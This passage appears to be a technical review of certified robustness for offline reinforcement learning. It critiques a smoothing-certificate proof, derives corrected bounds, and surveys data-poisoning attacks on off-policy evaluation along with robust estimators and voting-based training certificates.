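Yao and Du then add the percentile bound of Wu and colleagues, which they apply to $m$ smoothed returns. They believe the online analysis carries over to the offline setting unchanged.

### The experiments

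The tests use the simulated tasks CartPole, HalfCheetah and Reacher. For each task, Yao and Du collect a log with several behaviour policies, train a target policy offline with BCQ, and compute intervals for its smoothed version. These intervals are about as long as those from the online method of Wu and colleagues over a range of confidence levels, and they shrink as the log grows in all three tasks. Training the target policy with CQL instead of BCQ makes little difference.

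For the linear setting, they describe each state with random Fourier features (sines and cosines of random combinations of the inputs), using ten features per state dimension. They fit the rewards to these features by linear regression and replace the logged rewards with the fitted ones. They then compare three noise draws with the mean of the three policies. The resulting interval is for the value under the fitted rewards, so regression error shifts the value being estimated without widening the interval.

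For adversarial training on CartPole, Yao and Du use a gradient attack to alter the observations in a fixed share of the training rows, but leave the actions, rewards and next states unchanged. The confidence interval for the policy trained on these data is 0.0161 long, compared with 0.0648 for the policy trained on clean data.

The length of an interval measures how uncertain the analyst is about a policy's value, not how much an attacker can reduce that value, so this is not a fourfold gain in robustness. For example, a CartPole policy that always pushes left drops the pole almost at once, in nearly the same way every time, so its value is easy to estimate precisely.

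A short interval may still miss the true value. Yao and Du report interval lengths but no coverage rates. All three tasks have simulators, so they could have measured coverage, as Dai and colleagues did on their smaller tasks. Each log used in such a test would have to be separate from the one used to train the policy.

The CartPole interval lengths are in units of reward per step, which averages 1.0 because the agent earns 1 for every step until the pole falls. If episodes restart after a fall, as in the infinite-horizon versions of tasks that Dai and colleagues use, every policy earns exactly 1 per step, leaving nothing to estimate. An interval of positive length then shows only that the fitted correction ratios do not average exactly 1.

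If the reward instead stays at 0 after a fall, the normalised value does distinguish good policies from bad. With a discount of 0.99, keeping the pole up for 20 steps is worth 0.18 and keeping it up for 200 is worth 0.87. But then the average would not be 1.0. Yao and Du also remark that the adversarially trained policy earns less per step than the original, which is impossible under the first convention. So it is unclear what quantity the intervals of length 0.0161 and 0.0648 are for.

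### Where the proof fails

The objections below come from working through the proof, not from a published critique. Each has a small example you can check by hand.

The displayed bound applies to the smoothed policy when every reading is true, so it does not account for an attack. This is easy to miss because the paper uses $\varepsilon$ for both the attack size and the error probability, which is written $\eta$ here. In the clinic with $\sigma=1$, a very long log would bring the bound close to 0.80, but an attacker who shifts every reading by 1.5 reduces the policy's value to 0.75.

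The Hoeffding margin uses the wrong range. Hoeffding's inequality requires the range of the policy's value across noise draws, but the formula uses the width of each confidence interval, which measures how precisely the log determines the value for one draw. Suppose each draw in the clinic is a single number added to every reading. With probability 0.84 the resulting policy treats all ill patients and is worth 0.81; otherwise it treats none and is worth 0.70. The average is 0.793. With a huge log, the interval widths shrink to zero, and so does the margin. Three draws all give 0.81 about 60% of the time, and the formula then gives a lower bound of 0.81, which is above the true average. Using the true range of 0.11 would give a margin of about 0.076 at 95% confidence, and so a valid bound of 0.73.

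The proof also treats dependent events as independent when it takes the chance that all $m$ intervals are correct to be $c^m$, where $c$ is the chance that one is correct. The intervals all come from the same log, so if that log happens to contain unusually many recoveries, they are all likely to be too high. Even if the product were right, it would be useless for large $m$, since $0.95^{100}$ is 0.006. The standard remedy is to divide the permitted error equally among the intervals. With 100 runs and a total permitted error of 5%, each lower limit would need a confidence level of 99.95%, which roughly doubles its margin.

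### Averaging policies

Algorithm 3 relies on the identity that, for a fixed function $f$, the average of its expectations under several distributions equals its expectation under the average distribution. In CoinDICE, however, the function changes from one policy to the next, because the optimisation fits a new $Q$, new correction ratios and new row weights for each policy. The identity therefore doesn't show that the average of $m$ policy values equals the value of the average policy.

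The average value of a set of policies generally differs from the value of their mean policy. For example, a task might have two steps and two actions, A and B, and pay 1 if the two actions match and 0 otherwise. A policy that always plays A and one that always plays B each earn 1, so their average value is 1. Their mean policy picks A or B at random at each step and earns 0.5. If the task instead pays 1 when the actions differ, both original policies earn 0 and the mean policy still earns 0.5, so a certificate computed from the mean policy would be too high for the average it is supposed to bound. The same problem can occur in linear models, because a finite task like this one is linear when it has one feature for each state-action pair.

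"Averaging" is also ambiguous for HalfCheetah and Reacher, where an action is a set of motor forces. The proof averages probabilities, so the mean policy must choose one of the $m$ policies' actions at random. Averaging the forces gives a different policy, which applies no force when half the policies push fully left and half push fully right.

The problem comes from fixing the noise before evaluating the policy. If each time step has its own fixed noise vector, averaging the values over many series of vectors gives the smoothed policy's value. But each series defines a policy that depends on the time step, and CoinDICE can't evaluate such a policy because its rows and functions don't include the time step. If the same vector applies at every step, CoinDICE can evaluate the policy, but the average is the value of a policy that draws noise once per episode. In the clinic, this average is 0.793,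 while the policy that draws fresh noise each week has a value of 0.798. The gap happens to be small there, but the smoothing guarantee does not cover noise drawn once per episode.

The solution is simply to draw fresh noise whenever the calculation needs an action. The smoothed policy is then one ordinary policy that happens to choose at random, with

$$\pi'(a\mid s)=\Pr\big[\pi(s+\Delta)=a\big].$$

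CoinDICE's theory already covers policies of this kind, so one run is enough, without a loop over noise draws, a Hoeffding margin or a product of probabilities. Algorithm 3 comes close to this calculation when $m$ is large, but not with three draws. In the clinic example, all three noisy readings of 6 lead to treatment with 60% probability, and the mean policy then treats every ill patient, as the original policy does without noise.

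### Percentiles need individual returns

The percentile step includes the attack, but its input is wrong. The binomial sum requires $m$ independent returns, each from a single episode and subject to that episode's randomness. Off-policy evaluation produces expected values, which average out that randomness.

Suppose each episode of a task returns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the smoothed policy succeeds 80% of the time. A hundred CoinDICE runs would all give numbers close to 0.8. For an attack with a total shift of 1.5 standard deviations, the rule picks the third smallest number and certifies a median return of about 0.8. The smoothing theorem guarantees only a 26% success rate under such an attack, and Kumar and colleagues show that in some tasks the rate does fall that far, which makes the median return 0.

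The expectation bound has a suitable input but doesn't account for the attack. The percentile bound does, but it needs returns that CoinDICE can't supply.

### A lower limit that survives the attack

A sound certificate needs only one number from the log, a lower confidence limit $L$ for the smoothed policy's unattacked value, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible returns. Write $s=B/\sigma$ for the attacker's total budget in noise standard deviations. The certified value is then

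$$C=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(L)-s\big).$$

The argument takes a few lines. It joins published theorems, but the combination itself has had no peer review and no experimental test.

Let $X$ be the scaled return of one episode. The mean of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the integral of its chance of exceeding each threshold, so $\mathbb{E}[X]=\int_0^1\Pr[X>x]\,dx$. The event $X>x$ is one to which the theorem of Kumar and colleagues applies, even if the attacker reacts to what happens during the episode. Under attack its probability is at least $g(\Pr[X>x])$, where $g(p)=\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-s)$. The slope of $g$ is $e^{sz-s^2/2}$ with $z=\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The slope increases with $p$, so $g$ is convex, and the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Therefore

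$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}[X]\ \ge\ \int_0^1 g\big(\Pr[X>x]\big)\,dx\ \ge\ g\big(\mathbb{E}[X]\big)\ \ge\ g(L).$$

The last step holds whenever $L$ is at or below the true mean, which happens with the stated 95% probability. (There is also a shortcut. Kumar and colleagues let the event involve some chance of its own, so imagine tossing a coin after each episode that lands heads with probability $X$. "Heads" is a single event with probability $\mathbb{E}[X]$, and the theorem gives the same bound directly.)

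Suppose CoinDICE gives $L=0.85$ and the attacker can shift each of 200 steps by 0.05. With $\sigma=1$, the attacker's total budget is 0.71 standard deviations. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.85)=1.04$, the certified value is $\Phi(1.04-0.71)=\Phi(0.33)$, or about 0.63.

| Lower limit $L$ | Shift 0.25 | Shift 0.71 | Shift 1.5 | Shift 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.02 |
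| 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

A single 5% error allowance covers the whole table. If $L$ is correct, the bound is correct for every attack size, so the analyst can report the full row for a policy. An analyst who tries several noise levels still has to divide the permitted error among them.

In the worked case, sampling error lowers the certified value much less than the attack does. If the point estimate behind $L=0.85$ was 0.87, eliminating sampling error would raise the certified value only from 0.63 to 0.66. A clinic that wants a better certificate should therefore look for a policy that tolerates more noise before paying for more data.

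To compute $L$, the analyst should set aside part of the log that was not used in training, and fix $\sigma$, the reward range and the confidence level before looking at it. The range must cover every possible reward, not just those in the log, because a rare larger loss or gain would break the scaling. Any method that gives a valid lower limit for a randomised policy can be used, including the kernel interval where its wider limit is still useful. *Distributional Shift-Aware Off-Policy Interval Estimation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) also constructs intervals for infinite-horizon values from data produced by unknown behaviour policies, and treats the mismatch between the log and the target policy as one of the two main difficulties. If $L$ comes from CoinDICE, the certificate's confidence level is also approximate, and it depends on the same assumptions about features and independent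 rows.

If the policy reads several recent frames, each frame has to keep the same noise from one step to the next. The analyst can attach a noise vector to each logged frame, carry that vector over from the row's current state to its next state, and treat the noise as part of the state.

### Discounting and the length of the episode

CoinDICE estimates a discounted value over an endless sequence of steps, but the smoothing theorem covers a game with a fixed number of steps. Kumar and colleagues note that a long enough finite game approximates a discounted endless one, because later rewards carry almost no weight. If the attacker has a single budget for the whole run, that budget stays the same as the game gets longer and the approximation error vanishes, so the formula for $C$ applies unchanged.

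An attacker with a limit of $\varepsilon$ per step gains budget as the game gets longer, so the analyst has to choose a cut-off. With rewards between 0 and 1, everything after step $H$ is worth at most $\gamma^H$ on the normalised scale. Removing this amount from $L$, rescaling, applying the shift and counting later rewards as zero gives

$$C_H=(1-\gamma^H)\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(\frac{L-\gamma^H}{1-\gamma^H}\Big)-\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt H}{\sigma}\right).$$

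With $L=0.85$, a discount of 0.99, $\sigma=1$ and a shift of 0.05 per step, a cut-off at 200 steps certifies a value of 0.51. A cut-off at 459 steps, where only 1% of the weight remains, certifies just 0.48 because the attacker's budget grows with the number of steps. The best cut-off is about 270 steps, which certifies 0.53. The analyst can search for it because the bound holds for every cut-off $H$ at once whenever $L$ is correct.

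This still gives the attacker too much credit. An alteration at step 250 cannot change the reward at step 10, yet the formula charges the whole budget against every reward. The reward at step $t$ depends on only the first $t+1$ observations, so the shift that matters for it is $s_t=\varepsilon\sqrt{t+1}/\sigma$. If $p_t$ is the unattacked expected reward at step $t$, the value under attack is at least

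$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_t)-s_t\big).$$

The log gives a weighted average of the $p_t$, which is at least $L$, but not the separate values. The analyst can therefore find the $p_t$ that minimize the sum while keeping that average at $L$. This problem is convex, and at its solution every step has the same slope $e^{s_tz_t-s_t^2/2}$, where $z_t=\Phi^{-1}(p_t)$, so a search over one number solves it. In the example, this raises the certified bound from 0.53 to about 0.71 for the same log and attacker.

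If a task ends after $H$ steps, adding a final state with zero reward is better than restarting the task as Dai and colleagues do. Restarting joins many episodes into one long run, so the attacker's budget accumulates across all of them. The state should also record how many steps remain, since its value depends on that number. The highest possible normalised return is now $1-\gamma^H$, so the analyst divides $L$ by that before applying the shift.

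The result still applies only to discounted reward. In a 200-step task with a discount of 0.99, the second hundred steps carry 27% of the weight, so a policy that often fails late can still have a good certificate. Someone who cares equally about every step needs a discount much closer to 1, which makes the policy's value harder to estimate from the log.

### Bounding the whole distribution from a log

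The formula for $C$ uses only the mean return, so it has to assume the worst distribution with that mean, in which 85% of episodes return 1 and the rest return 0. If every episode returned exactly 0.85, no attack within a finite budget could lower the return, because the theorem implies that an event with probability 1 keeps that probability under such an attack. Most policies lie between these two cases, and information about the spread of returns would raise the certificate.

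Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, estimate the entire distribution from logged trajectories. Their estimator gives each trajectory its importance weight $\omega_i$ and adds up the weights of those whose return $G_i$ is at most $\nu$:

$$\hat F(\nu)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\omega_i\,\mathbf 1\{G_i\le\nu\}.$$

For each $\nu$ this is correct on average. To bound the whole distribution, Chandak and colleagues choose a few return levels, compute a confidence interval for the distribution at each, and divide the permitted error among the intervals. Between these levels they use the fact that a cumulative distribution never decreases. The resulting band contains the whole true distribution with 95% probability, for a log of any size. The inequality that Kumar and colleagues use for the distribution of returns from trial runs does not apply here, because it assumes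 that every episode counts equally, and these weights differ and need not add up to 1.

The band provides the missing input to the percentile step. If its upper edge at $\nu$ is $F_+(\nu)$, then under attack the chance of a return of $\nu$ or less is at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(F_+(\nu))+s)$. Suppose the band shows that at most 10% of episodes return 50 or less without an attack. With a shift of 0.71, at most about 28% do so under attack, so the 30th percentile is still above 50. Since the band covers all return levels together, the analyst can bound the median, the mean and the average of the worst tenth of episodes without dividing the allowed error probability among them.

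Like other methods that weight whole trajectories, this one needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities and works poorly over long horizons. Chandak and colleagues think the horizon problem may be unavoidable when the observations do not capture everything relevant about the past. Their method covers that case, unlike CoinDICE. For a treatment course of three or four decisions with recorded probabilities, the band is probably the better choice.

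### Data support for noisy actions

The log does not have to include attacks, because the theorem uses only the smoothed policy's behaviour when it is not under attack. But the log does have to cover that behaviour, including actions that the policy takes only because of the added noise.

With $\sigma=1$, the clinic's smoothed policy treats 16% of the well patients it sees. These treatments take up 13% of its discounted time and none of the original policy's. The clinic's log contains 60 such treatments, so their correction ratio is only 2.1. The ratio for treated ill patients falls from 3.8 to 3.4 because the smoothed policy treats fewer of them. The effective sample size rises from 516 rows to about 595, so smoothing makes the estimate slightly easier on this log.

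Now suppose the physicians had never treated a well patient. The log would still fully support the original policy, but it would contain no data on treating well patients, which the smoothed policy does regularly. Because rewards are never negative, the analyst can still get a valid bound by assuming zero reward after a patient's first such treatment. This assumption reduces the smoothed policy's value from 0.80 to 0.35, before accounting for any sampling error or attack.

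Less noise makes unsupported actions rarer, but it also makes the same attack larger in standard deviations. The clinic's equations give the certified values against an attacker with a total budget of 0.5, ignoring sampling error:

| Treated well patients in the log | Noise $\sigma$ | Value without attack, or its bound | Certified value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Yes | 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
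| None | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| None | 1 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

The larger noise gives the better certificate only when the log has good support. An analyst who chose $\sigma$ in a simulator, where every action has data, could easily choose too much noise for the log.

A neural network inside CoinDICE would hide the missing treatments, so the analyst should look for them before running CoinDICE. At each candidate noise level, the analyst should sample the smoothed policy's actions on the logged states and check how often the log contains those actions in similar states. This check uses no rewards or outcomes, but it can still influence which policy the analyst certifies, so it should be done on the training half of the log.

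## Keeping the interval valid when the logged data are corrupted

The certificate $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(L)-s)$ accounts for an attacker who shifts observations, but its input $L$ is computed from the logged data. If somebody has altered the log, $L$ may be too high, which would make the certificate too high as well.

Suppose the clinic's ill patients recover half the time with or without the treatment, so the target policy's true value is 0.70. Of the 50 treated patients, 25 recovered, and the uncorrupted log gives a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.77. An attacker who wants the treatment approved rewrites the 25 failures as recoveries, which changes 2.5% of the log. The analyst now sees 50 recoveries out of 50 and computes an interval of 0.81 to 0.84. This interval is less than a third as wide as the original, because the treated patients' recorded outcomes no longer vary, and it lies about 0.1 above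 the true value.

### What poisoning does to value estimates

Lobo, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods*, looked for the most damaging small changes to a log. Their attack uses influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, to measure the rate at which the final estimate changes when a record changes slightly. A record affects the estimate directly, by entering it, and indirectly, by affecting whatever model the evaluator fits. Derivatives give both effects from a single fit, so the attacker doesn't have to refit the model for every possible set of altered records. The attack picks the records with the largest influence and moves each one in the most harmful direction. Since this relies on a linear approximation, a stronger attack may exist.

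The experiments tested five estimators. Bellman residual minimisation (BRM) fits a Q-function. Per-decision importance sampling (PDIS) weights each reward by the steps up to that point, weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights, and the consistent per-decision variant (CPDIS) does both. The weighted doubly robust method (WDR) combines importance weights with a fitted Q-function. The tasks were two medical simulators, for cancer and HIV, and three control problems. The attacker altered only the recorded states, in 3% to 5% of the rows, by up to half the typical distance between two states. The table gives the error as a percentage of the estimate from the clean log.

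| Task | BRM | WIS | PDIS | CPDIS | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Under 1 | Under 1 | 9–11 | Under 1 | 3–4 |
| HIV | 343–441 | Under 1 | 1–2 | Under 1 | 140–893 |
| Gridworld | 95–98 | 0 | 97–98 | 0 | 26–27 |
| Cartpole | 0 | Under 1 | Over 4 billion | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car | Under 1 | 100 | 98–100 | 47–99 | Under 1 |

(The caption over these figures prints the share as 1.0, but the introduction gives 3% to 5%, and a separate HIV test at 5% produced similar errors.)

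WIS and CPDIS were the most robust overall, perhaps because dividing by the total weight limits the influence of any one record. But both failed on Mountain Car, where BRM and WDR were almost unaffected, so no estimator was robust on every task. Thin data support increased the errors. When the HIV behaviour policy acted at random 25% of the time instead of 5%, the error of WDR rose from 118% to 1,489%.

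As in the attacks on learning algorithms, random changes did far less damage than directed ones. Screening for outliers didn't help much. In the WDR tests, one standard detector found every altered row in the gridworld data but also flagged 90% of the genuine rows. Another found 1% to 8% of the altered rows across three tasks.

The attacker in these experiments knows the log, the target policy and the evaluator's method. Half the typical distance between two states is also a fairly large change to a record. Lobo and colleagues measured point estimates rather than intervals, so their results don't include coverage rates. However, an interval built around a wrong estimate shifts with the estimate.

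Later work shows that false rewards alone can be enough. *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) proves that an attacker who corrupts any fixed share of the rewards, however small, can make temporal-difference learning, an iterative method for evaluating a policy, converge to any value. However, the false rewards may need to be very large. To raise the average reward by 1 while corrupting one reward in a thousand, the attacker needs false rewards about 1,000 too high. An evaluator who knows the possible range of rewards can reject any that fall outside it.

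### An allowance for altered records

A known range leads to the simplest correction. Suppose an estimate is the average of $n$ weighted rewards $\tau_i r_i$, each between 0 and $W$, and an attacker may replace any $k$ of them. Each replacement changes the sum by at most $W$, so the average moves by at most $kW/n$. Subtracting this amount along with Hoeffding's margin gives

$$L_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tau_i r_i-\frac{kW}{n}-W\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

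If the genuine rows are independent, $L_k$ is at or below the policy value with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee holds even if the attacker sees the whole log before choosing which rows to replace, because the $kW/n$ step is arithmetic and holds for every choice.

With $W=10$, 1% of the rows corrupted, $\delta=0.05$ and an estimate of 0.81, the figures are:

| Rows | Sampling margin | Corruption allowance | Lower limit |
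|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.122 | 0.1 | 0.59 |
| 100,000 | 0.039 | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 0.1 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.1 | 0.71 |

More data removes the sampling error but leaves the allowance at 0.1, and a better estimator can't remove the problem entirely. Maity and Mitra prove that, for some problems, any estimator has an error of order $\sqrt\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ at least half the time when an attacker corrupts a share $\varepsilon$ of the rewards, no matter how many samples it uses. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) shows similarly that even infinite data cannot guarantee learning the best policy. More data does help when the attacker can corrupt only a fixed number of rows, because the corrupted share $k/n$ then falls as the log grows.

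Hoeffding's margin is wide, but it depends only on $W$, $n$ and $\delta$, which the attacker can't change. A margin computed from the observed variance is riskier, because forged records can shrink it, as they did in the clinic. An analyst who wants the narrower margin has to compute it for the worst $k$ alterations too.

The analyst can tighten the allowance of $kW/n$ by setting the $k$ largest weighted rewards to zero instead of subtracting $W$ for each false row. This is valid because the untouched rows add up to at least the sum of the $n-k$ smallest observed values. In the clinic's original log, the largest possible weighted reward is 3.8, but the largest observed one is 1.5. If the ratios were fixed in advance, the allowance for 20 false rows would be at most 0.03 instead of 0.076.

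The certificate against observation attacks can use the adjusted limit directly. With $L=0.85$ and a total shift of 0.71 standard deviations, the certified value was 0.63. An allowance of 0.1 for false records lowers $L$ to 0.75 and, with the same shift, the certified value to 0.49.

### When the ratios come from the tampered log

The formula treats each correction ratio as a fixed number, but most evaluators estimate the ratios from the same log.

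If the attacker forges only 20 recoveries for the useless treatment in the earlier example, the log shows 45 recoveries out of 50, and the estimate is 0.81. The largest ratio computed from this log is 3.8, so the allowance for 20 rows is 0.076, which lowers the estimate to 0.73. The policy is worth 0.70, so the "lower limit" would be too high even with unlimited data of this kind.

The 20 forged rows keep their original rewards, since an ill patient earns 0 that week whatever happens next. But they change the apparent effect of treatment, so the target policy seems to keep patients well 81% of the time instead of 70%. This raises the weight of each of the 540 rows for untreated well patients from 1.3 to 1.5, and the whole error comes from these rows, which the attacker didn't touch.

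Lobo and colleagues' evaluator has the same weakness because it estimates the behaviour policy from the tampered log. It uses no probability below 0.01, but a single step can still multiply a weight by 100, and PDIS multiplies these factors over an episode. This probably explains the error of several billion per cent on Cartpole.

The safest remedy is to take the treatment probabilities from a source the attacker can't reach, such as the protocol of a randomised trial. The analyst can then weight whole trajectories, cap every weight at a fixed $c$, and use the formula with $W$ equal to $c$ times the largest possible total reward. The count $k$ now refers to patients. If rewards are never negative, capping can only lower the expected estimate, so the lower limit remains valid. The cap also resolves an objection in the published NeurIPS 2020 reviews of an earlier paper on counterfeit records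 in off-policy evaluation, where one reviewer doubted that Hoeffding's inequality applied because importance-weighted returns have no upper bound.

For a small problem, the analyst can instead recompute everything under the worst $k$ alterations. If up to 20 rows in the clinic's data may be false, the worst case is that 20 of the 45 recorded recoveries were failures, and the one-sided lower limit is 0.65. With a neural network, searching every possible alteration is infeasible. An influence-function attack finds a harmful alteration but not necessarily the worst one, so an allowance based on it could be too small.

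### Why CoinDICE's reweighting does not cover false records

CoinDICE already considers many reweightings of the log, so it might seem to tolerate a few bad rows. It tolerates very few. Dropping $k$ of $n$ rows leaves weight $1/(n-k)$ on each of the others, and the KL divergence from the original weights is

$$\ln\frac{n}{n-k}\approx\frac kn.$$

For a 95% interval, Dai and colleagues allow a KL divergence of at most $1.92/n$, where 1.92 is half the chi-squared quantile. An analyst can therefore drop one row ($k = 1$) but not two. The limit would be three rows if the analyst forgot to halve the quantile, or if they correctly used the chi-squared divergence instead of KL.

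The radius allows dropping the same number of rows from ten thousand as from a million, because it shrinks as $1/n$. Dropping 1% of the rows requires a divergence of about 0.01, which is 52 times the radius at 10,000 rows and over 5,000 times the radius at a million. The finite-sample radius is much larger, but it also shrinks with more data, because its numerator grows only with $\ln n$ and its denominator is $n$. In the earlier example with very simple function classes, it would allow dropping 27% of 10,000 rows but only 0.5% of a million.

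Even a larger radius wouldn't help against the attacker who rewrites all 25 failed treatments, because the log would then contain no failed treatments to reweight.

### Remedies with a proof

If the attacker can add rows but not change or delete any, a ball whose radius doesn't shrink to zero is enough. Let $k$ of the $n$ rows be false. For any weights $w$ that use only the genuine rows,

$$\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\text{log})=\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,\text{genuine rows})+\ln\frac{n}{n-k}.$$

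A ball of radius $1.92/(n-k)+\ln\frac{n}{n-k}$ around the tampered log therefore contains every reweighting that the analyst would have considered with the genuine rows alone. The resulting interval contains the one from the clean log, so its coverage is at least as good. This also deals with learned ratios, because CoinDICE solves for the ratios again under each set of weights. The argument follows from the definition of CoinDICE, but it isn't a published result and has no experimental test. For an ordinary average with 1% false rows, the lower limit sits about 0.14 standard deviations below the estimate however long the log is. (Distributionally robust learning uses similar sets to choose a policy.)

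When the attacker can replace rows, the analyst needs an estimator that limits the effect of each value. Median-of-means splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. Suppose 100 of 10,000 values are false and each group has 25 values. At most 100 of the 400 groups contain a false value. If all 100 of those groups have averages that are too high, the median is the 200th lowest of the 300 clean averages. If the clean averages follow a bell curve, this is about 0.09 standard deviations of a single value above the true mean. Collecting a million values doesn't reduce this shift if 1% are still false and the group size stays the same, because a quarter of the groups can still contain a false value.

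This bound is tighter than $kW/n$ when values vary much less than their range allows. With $W=10$ and a standard deviation of 0.5, the possible shift is about 0.04 instead of 0.1.

Maity and Mitra apply the method to policy evaluation. They keep only widely spaced rows, which are nearly independent, and use the median of group averages for the part of the update that depends on rewards. Their error bound for the mean has one term that shrinks with more data and another proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. However, the data must come from the policy under evaluation, and the attacker may change only rewards, so their approach would not protect an offline evaluator against the clinic's forged recoveries, which are false next states.

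The trimmed mean limits extreme values directly. In the version analysed in *Robust multivariate mean estimation* (2019), one half of the data sets an upper and a lower cut-off, and the analyst pulls any value in the other half that lies outside them back to the nearest cut-off. The share beyond each cut-off is

$$8\eta+\frac{12\ln(4/\delta)}{N},$$

where $\eta$ is the corrupted share and $N$ is the number of values in each half. The proof allows an attacker to choose which values to replace after seeing them all. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025) also works with this kind of attacker, and develops confidence intervals from the estimator.

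With $\eta=1\%$, $N=10{,}000$ and $\delta=0.05$, each cut-off affects 8.5% of the values, which can ruin an estimate based on importance weights. In the earlier example, where the logged action matches the target policy's half the time, one four-step trajectory in 16 has weight 16 and the rest have weight zero. The matching trajectories make up 6.25% of the data, less than the 8.5% affected, so the upper cut-off is zero. The estimate is then also zero however good the policy is, which is a safe but uninformative lower limit.

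| Remedy | What the attacker may do | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|
| Allowance of $kW/n$ | Replace any $k$ weighted rewards | A bound on $k$, the range $W$, and ratios from a trusted source |
| Larger CoinDICE ball | Add $k$ rows | A bound on $k$ |
| Trimmed mean | Replace a share $\eta$ of the values | A bound on $\eta$ |
| Maity and Mitra's median-of-means | Corrupt each reward with probability $\varepsilon$ | The share $\varepsilon$, and how quickly successive rows become independent |

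Several learning algorithms use the same tools. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) uses a trimmed mean that takes the corrupted share as an input, and *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) gets a tighter error bound by setting the cut-offs at the known range of the clean values. Both the second paper and Maity and Mitra state their bounds up to an unspecified constant. These bounds show how the error grows with the corrupted share, but a certificate needs a number, so the analyst would have to extract the constant from the proof.

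### When nobody knows the corrupted share

All of these methods need at least an upper bound on the share of corrupted data, and a clinic that suspects tampering seldom has one. A good estimate may still be possible without that bound, but a valid interval is much harder to construct. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (2026) explains that the error of a robust estimate depends on the unknown share, so the analyst can't tell how wide to make the interval.

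*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) calculates how much longer a confidence interval for the mean of a normal distribution must be when the analyst doesn't know what share of the data is corrupted. As summarized in *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025), the best possible length for $n$ values is of order $1/\sqrt n+\varepsilon$ when the analyst knows the share $\varepsilon$, and $1/\sqrt{\ln n}+1/\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}$ otherwise. Ignoring constants, these lengths are 0.02 and 0.80 for 10,000 values with 1% corruption. With a million values, the second is still 0.74.

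Even this depends on knowing that the clean data follow a bell curve, which makes some forgeries detectable. The clinic's outcomes are only recoveries and failures, so if a log shows 45 recoveries out of 50, no calculation on that log can determine whether the treatment works or somebody forged 20 of those recoveries.

The analyst can still report how much corruption is possible without changing the decision. Suppose the clinic will approve a policy only if its value is at least 0.75. In the example with a million rows, $W=10$ and trusted ratios, the lower limit without corruption is 0.798. The approval holds if $kW/n$ is at most 0.048, which allows 4,776 false rows, or 0.48% of the log. Finding this number does not use up any of the permitted error, because if $L_0$ is correct for the clean log, then $L_k$ is correct for every $k$ at once.

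For the clinic's own log of 1,000 rows, recomputing the limit under the worst alterations gives a break-even point of seven false recoveries. The one-sided lower limit is 0.754 with seven and 0.749 with eight. The clinic can compare the break-even point with what it knows about its records. If one clerk entered the outcomes of ten treated patients and nobody checked them, more than seven could be false, so the clinic should verify all ten before it approves the policy. If the policy was also trained on these records, the break-even point applies only to its estimated value. Determining whether the false rows changed the learner's choice of policy requires a separate certificate for the training process.

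## Certifying training against poisoned trajectories

The clinic's break-even point of seven false recoveries applies to its estimate of one policy's value. It does not show whether false records would have made a learner choose a different policy. Two methods address that question by limiting how much any one trajectory can influence training. COPA divides the log among many learners and combines their votes, and MuCD adds random noise to every training step. Both assume that the attacker alters only the training data and that the deployed policy receives true observations.

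### Splitting the log and voting

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the logged trajectories into $u$ parts and trains a separate policy on each. At every state, each policy votes for an action, and the deployed policy takes the action with the most votes.

The analyst assigns each trajectory to one of $u$ parts using a hash, a fixed calculation that turns the trajectory into a whole number. The remainder after dividing that number by $u$ gives the part. For Atari games, the hash is the sum of all pixel values in all frames. Because the hash depends only on the trajectory itself, adding a forged trajectory cannot move genuine ones to different parts. If the analyst instead assigned trajectories to the parts in turn, inserting one near the start would change every part.

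Adding or removing one trajectory therefore changes one part, and so at most one policy. In the worst case that policy's vote moves from the winning action $a$ to a rival $a'$, which cuts the lead by two. If the actions have $n_a$ and $n_{a'}$ votes, $K$ changes leave a lead of at least $n_a-n_{a'}-2K$. The winning action is safe as long as

$$K\le\Big\lfloor\frac{n_a-n_{a'}-t}{2}\Big\rfloor\quad\text{for every rival }a',$$

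where $t$ is 1 if the rival wins ties and 0 if it loses them.

Suppose 50 policies vote 35 to 15 for an action. Ten changes to the training data can bring the vote to 25 to 25, so the action survives ten changes if it wins ties and nine if it does not. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the original is removed from one part of the data and the forgery may be added to another. A tolerance of ten changes therefore covers only five replaced trajectories.

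The rule holds with certainty for any learning algorithm, provided that training twice on the same part gives the same policy. The analyst therefore has to fix the random seeds and anything else that could vary between runs.

Even a unanimous vote among 50 policies tolerates at most 25 changes, however long the log is. Splitting the log into more parts raises this limit but leaves each policy with less data. On the road-crossing game Freeway, using the standard deep Q-learning algorithm DQN, Wu and colleagues report an average tolerance of 9.9 changes with 30 parts and 16.8 with 50.

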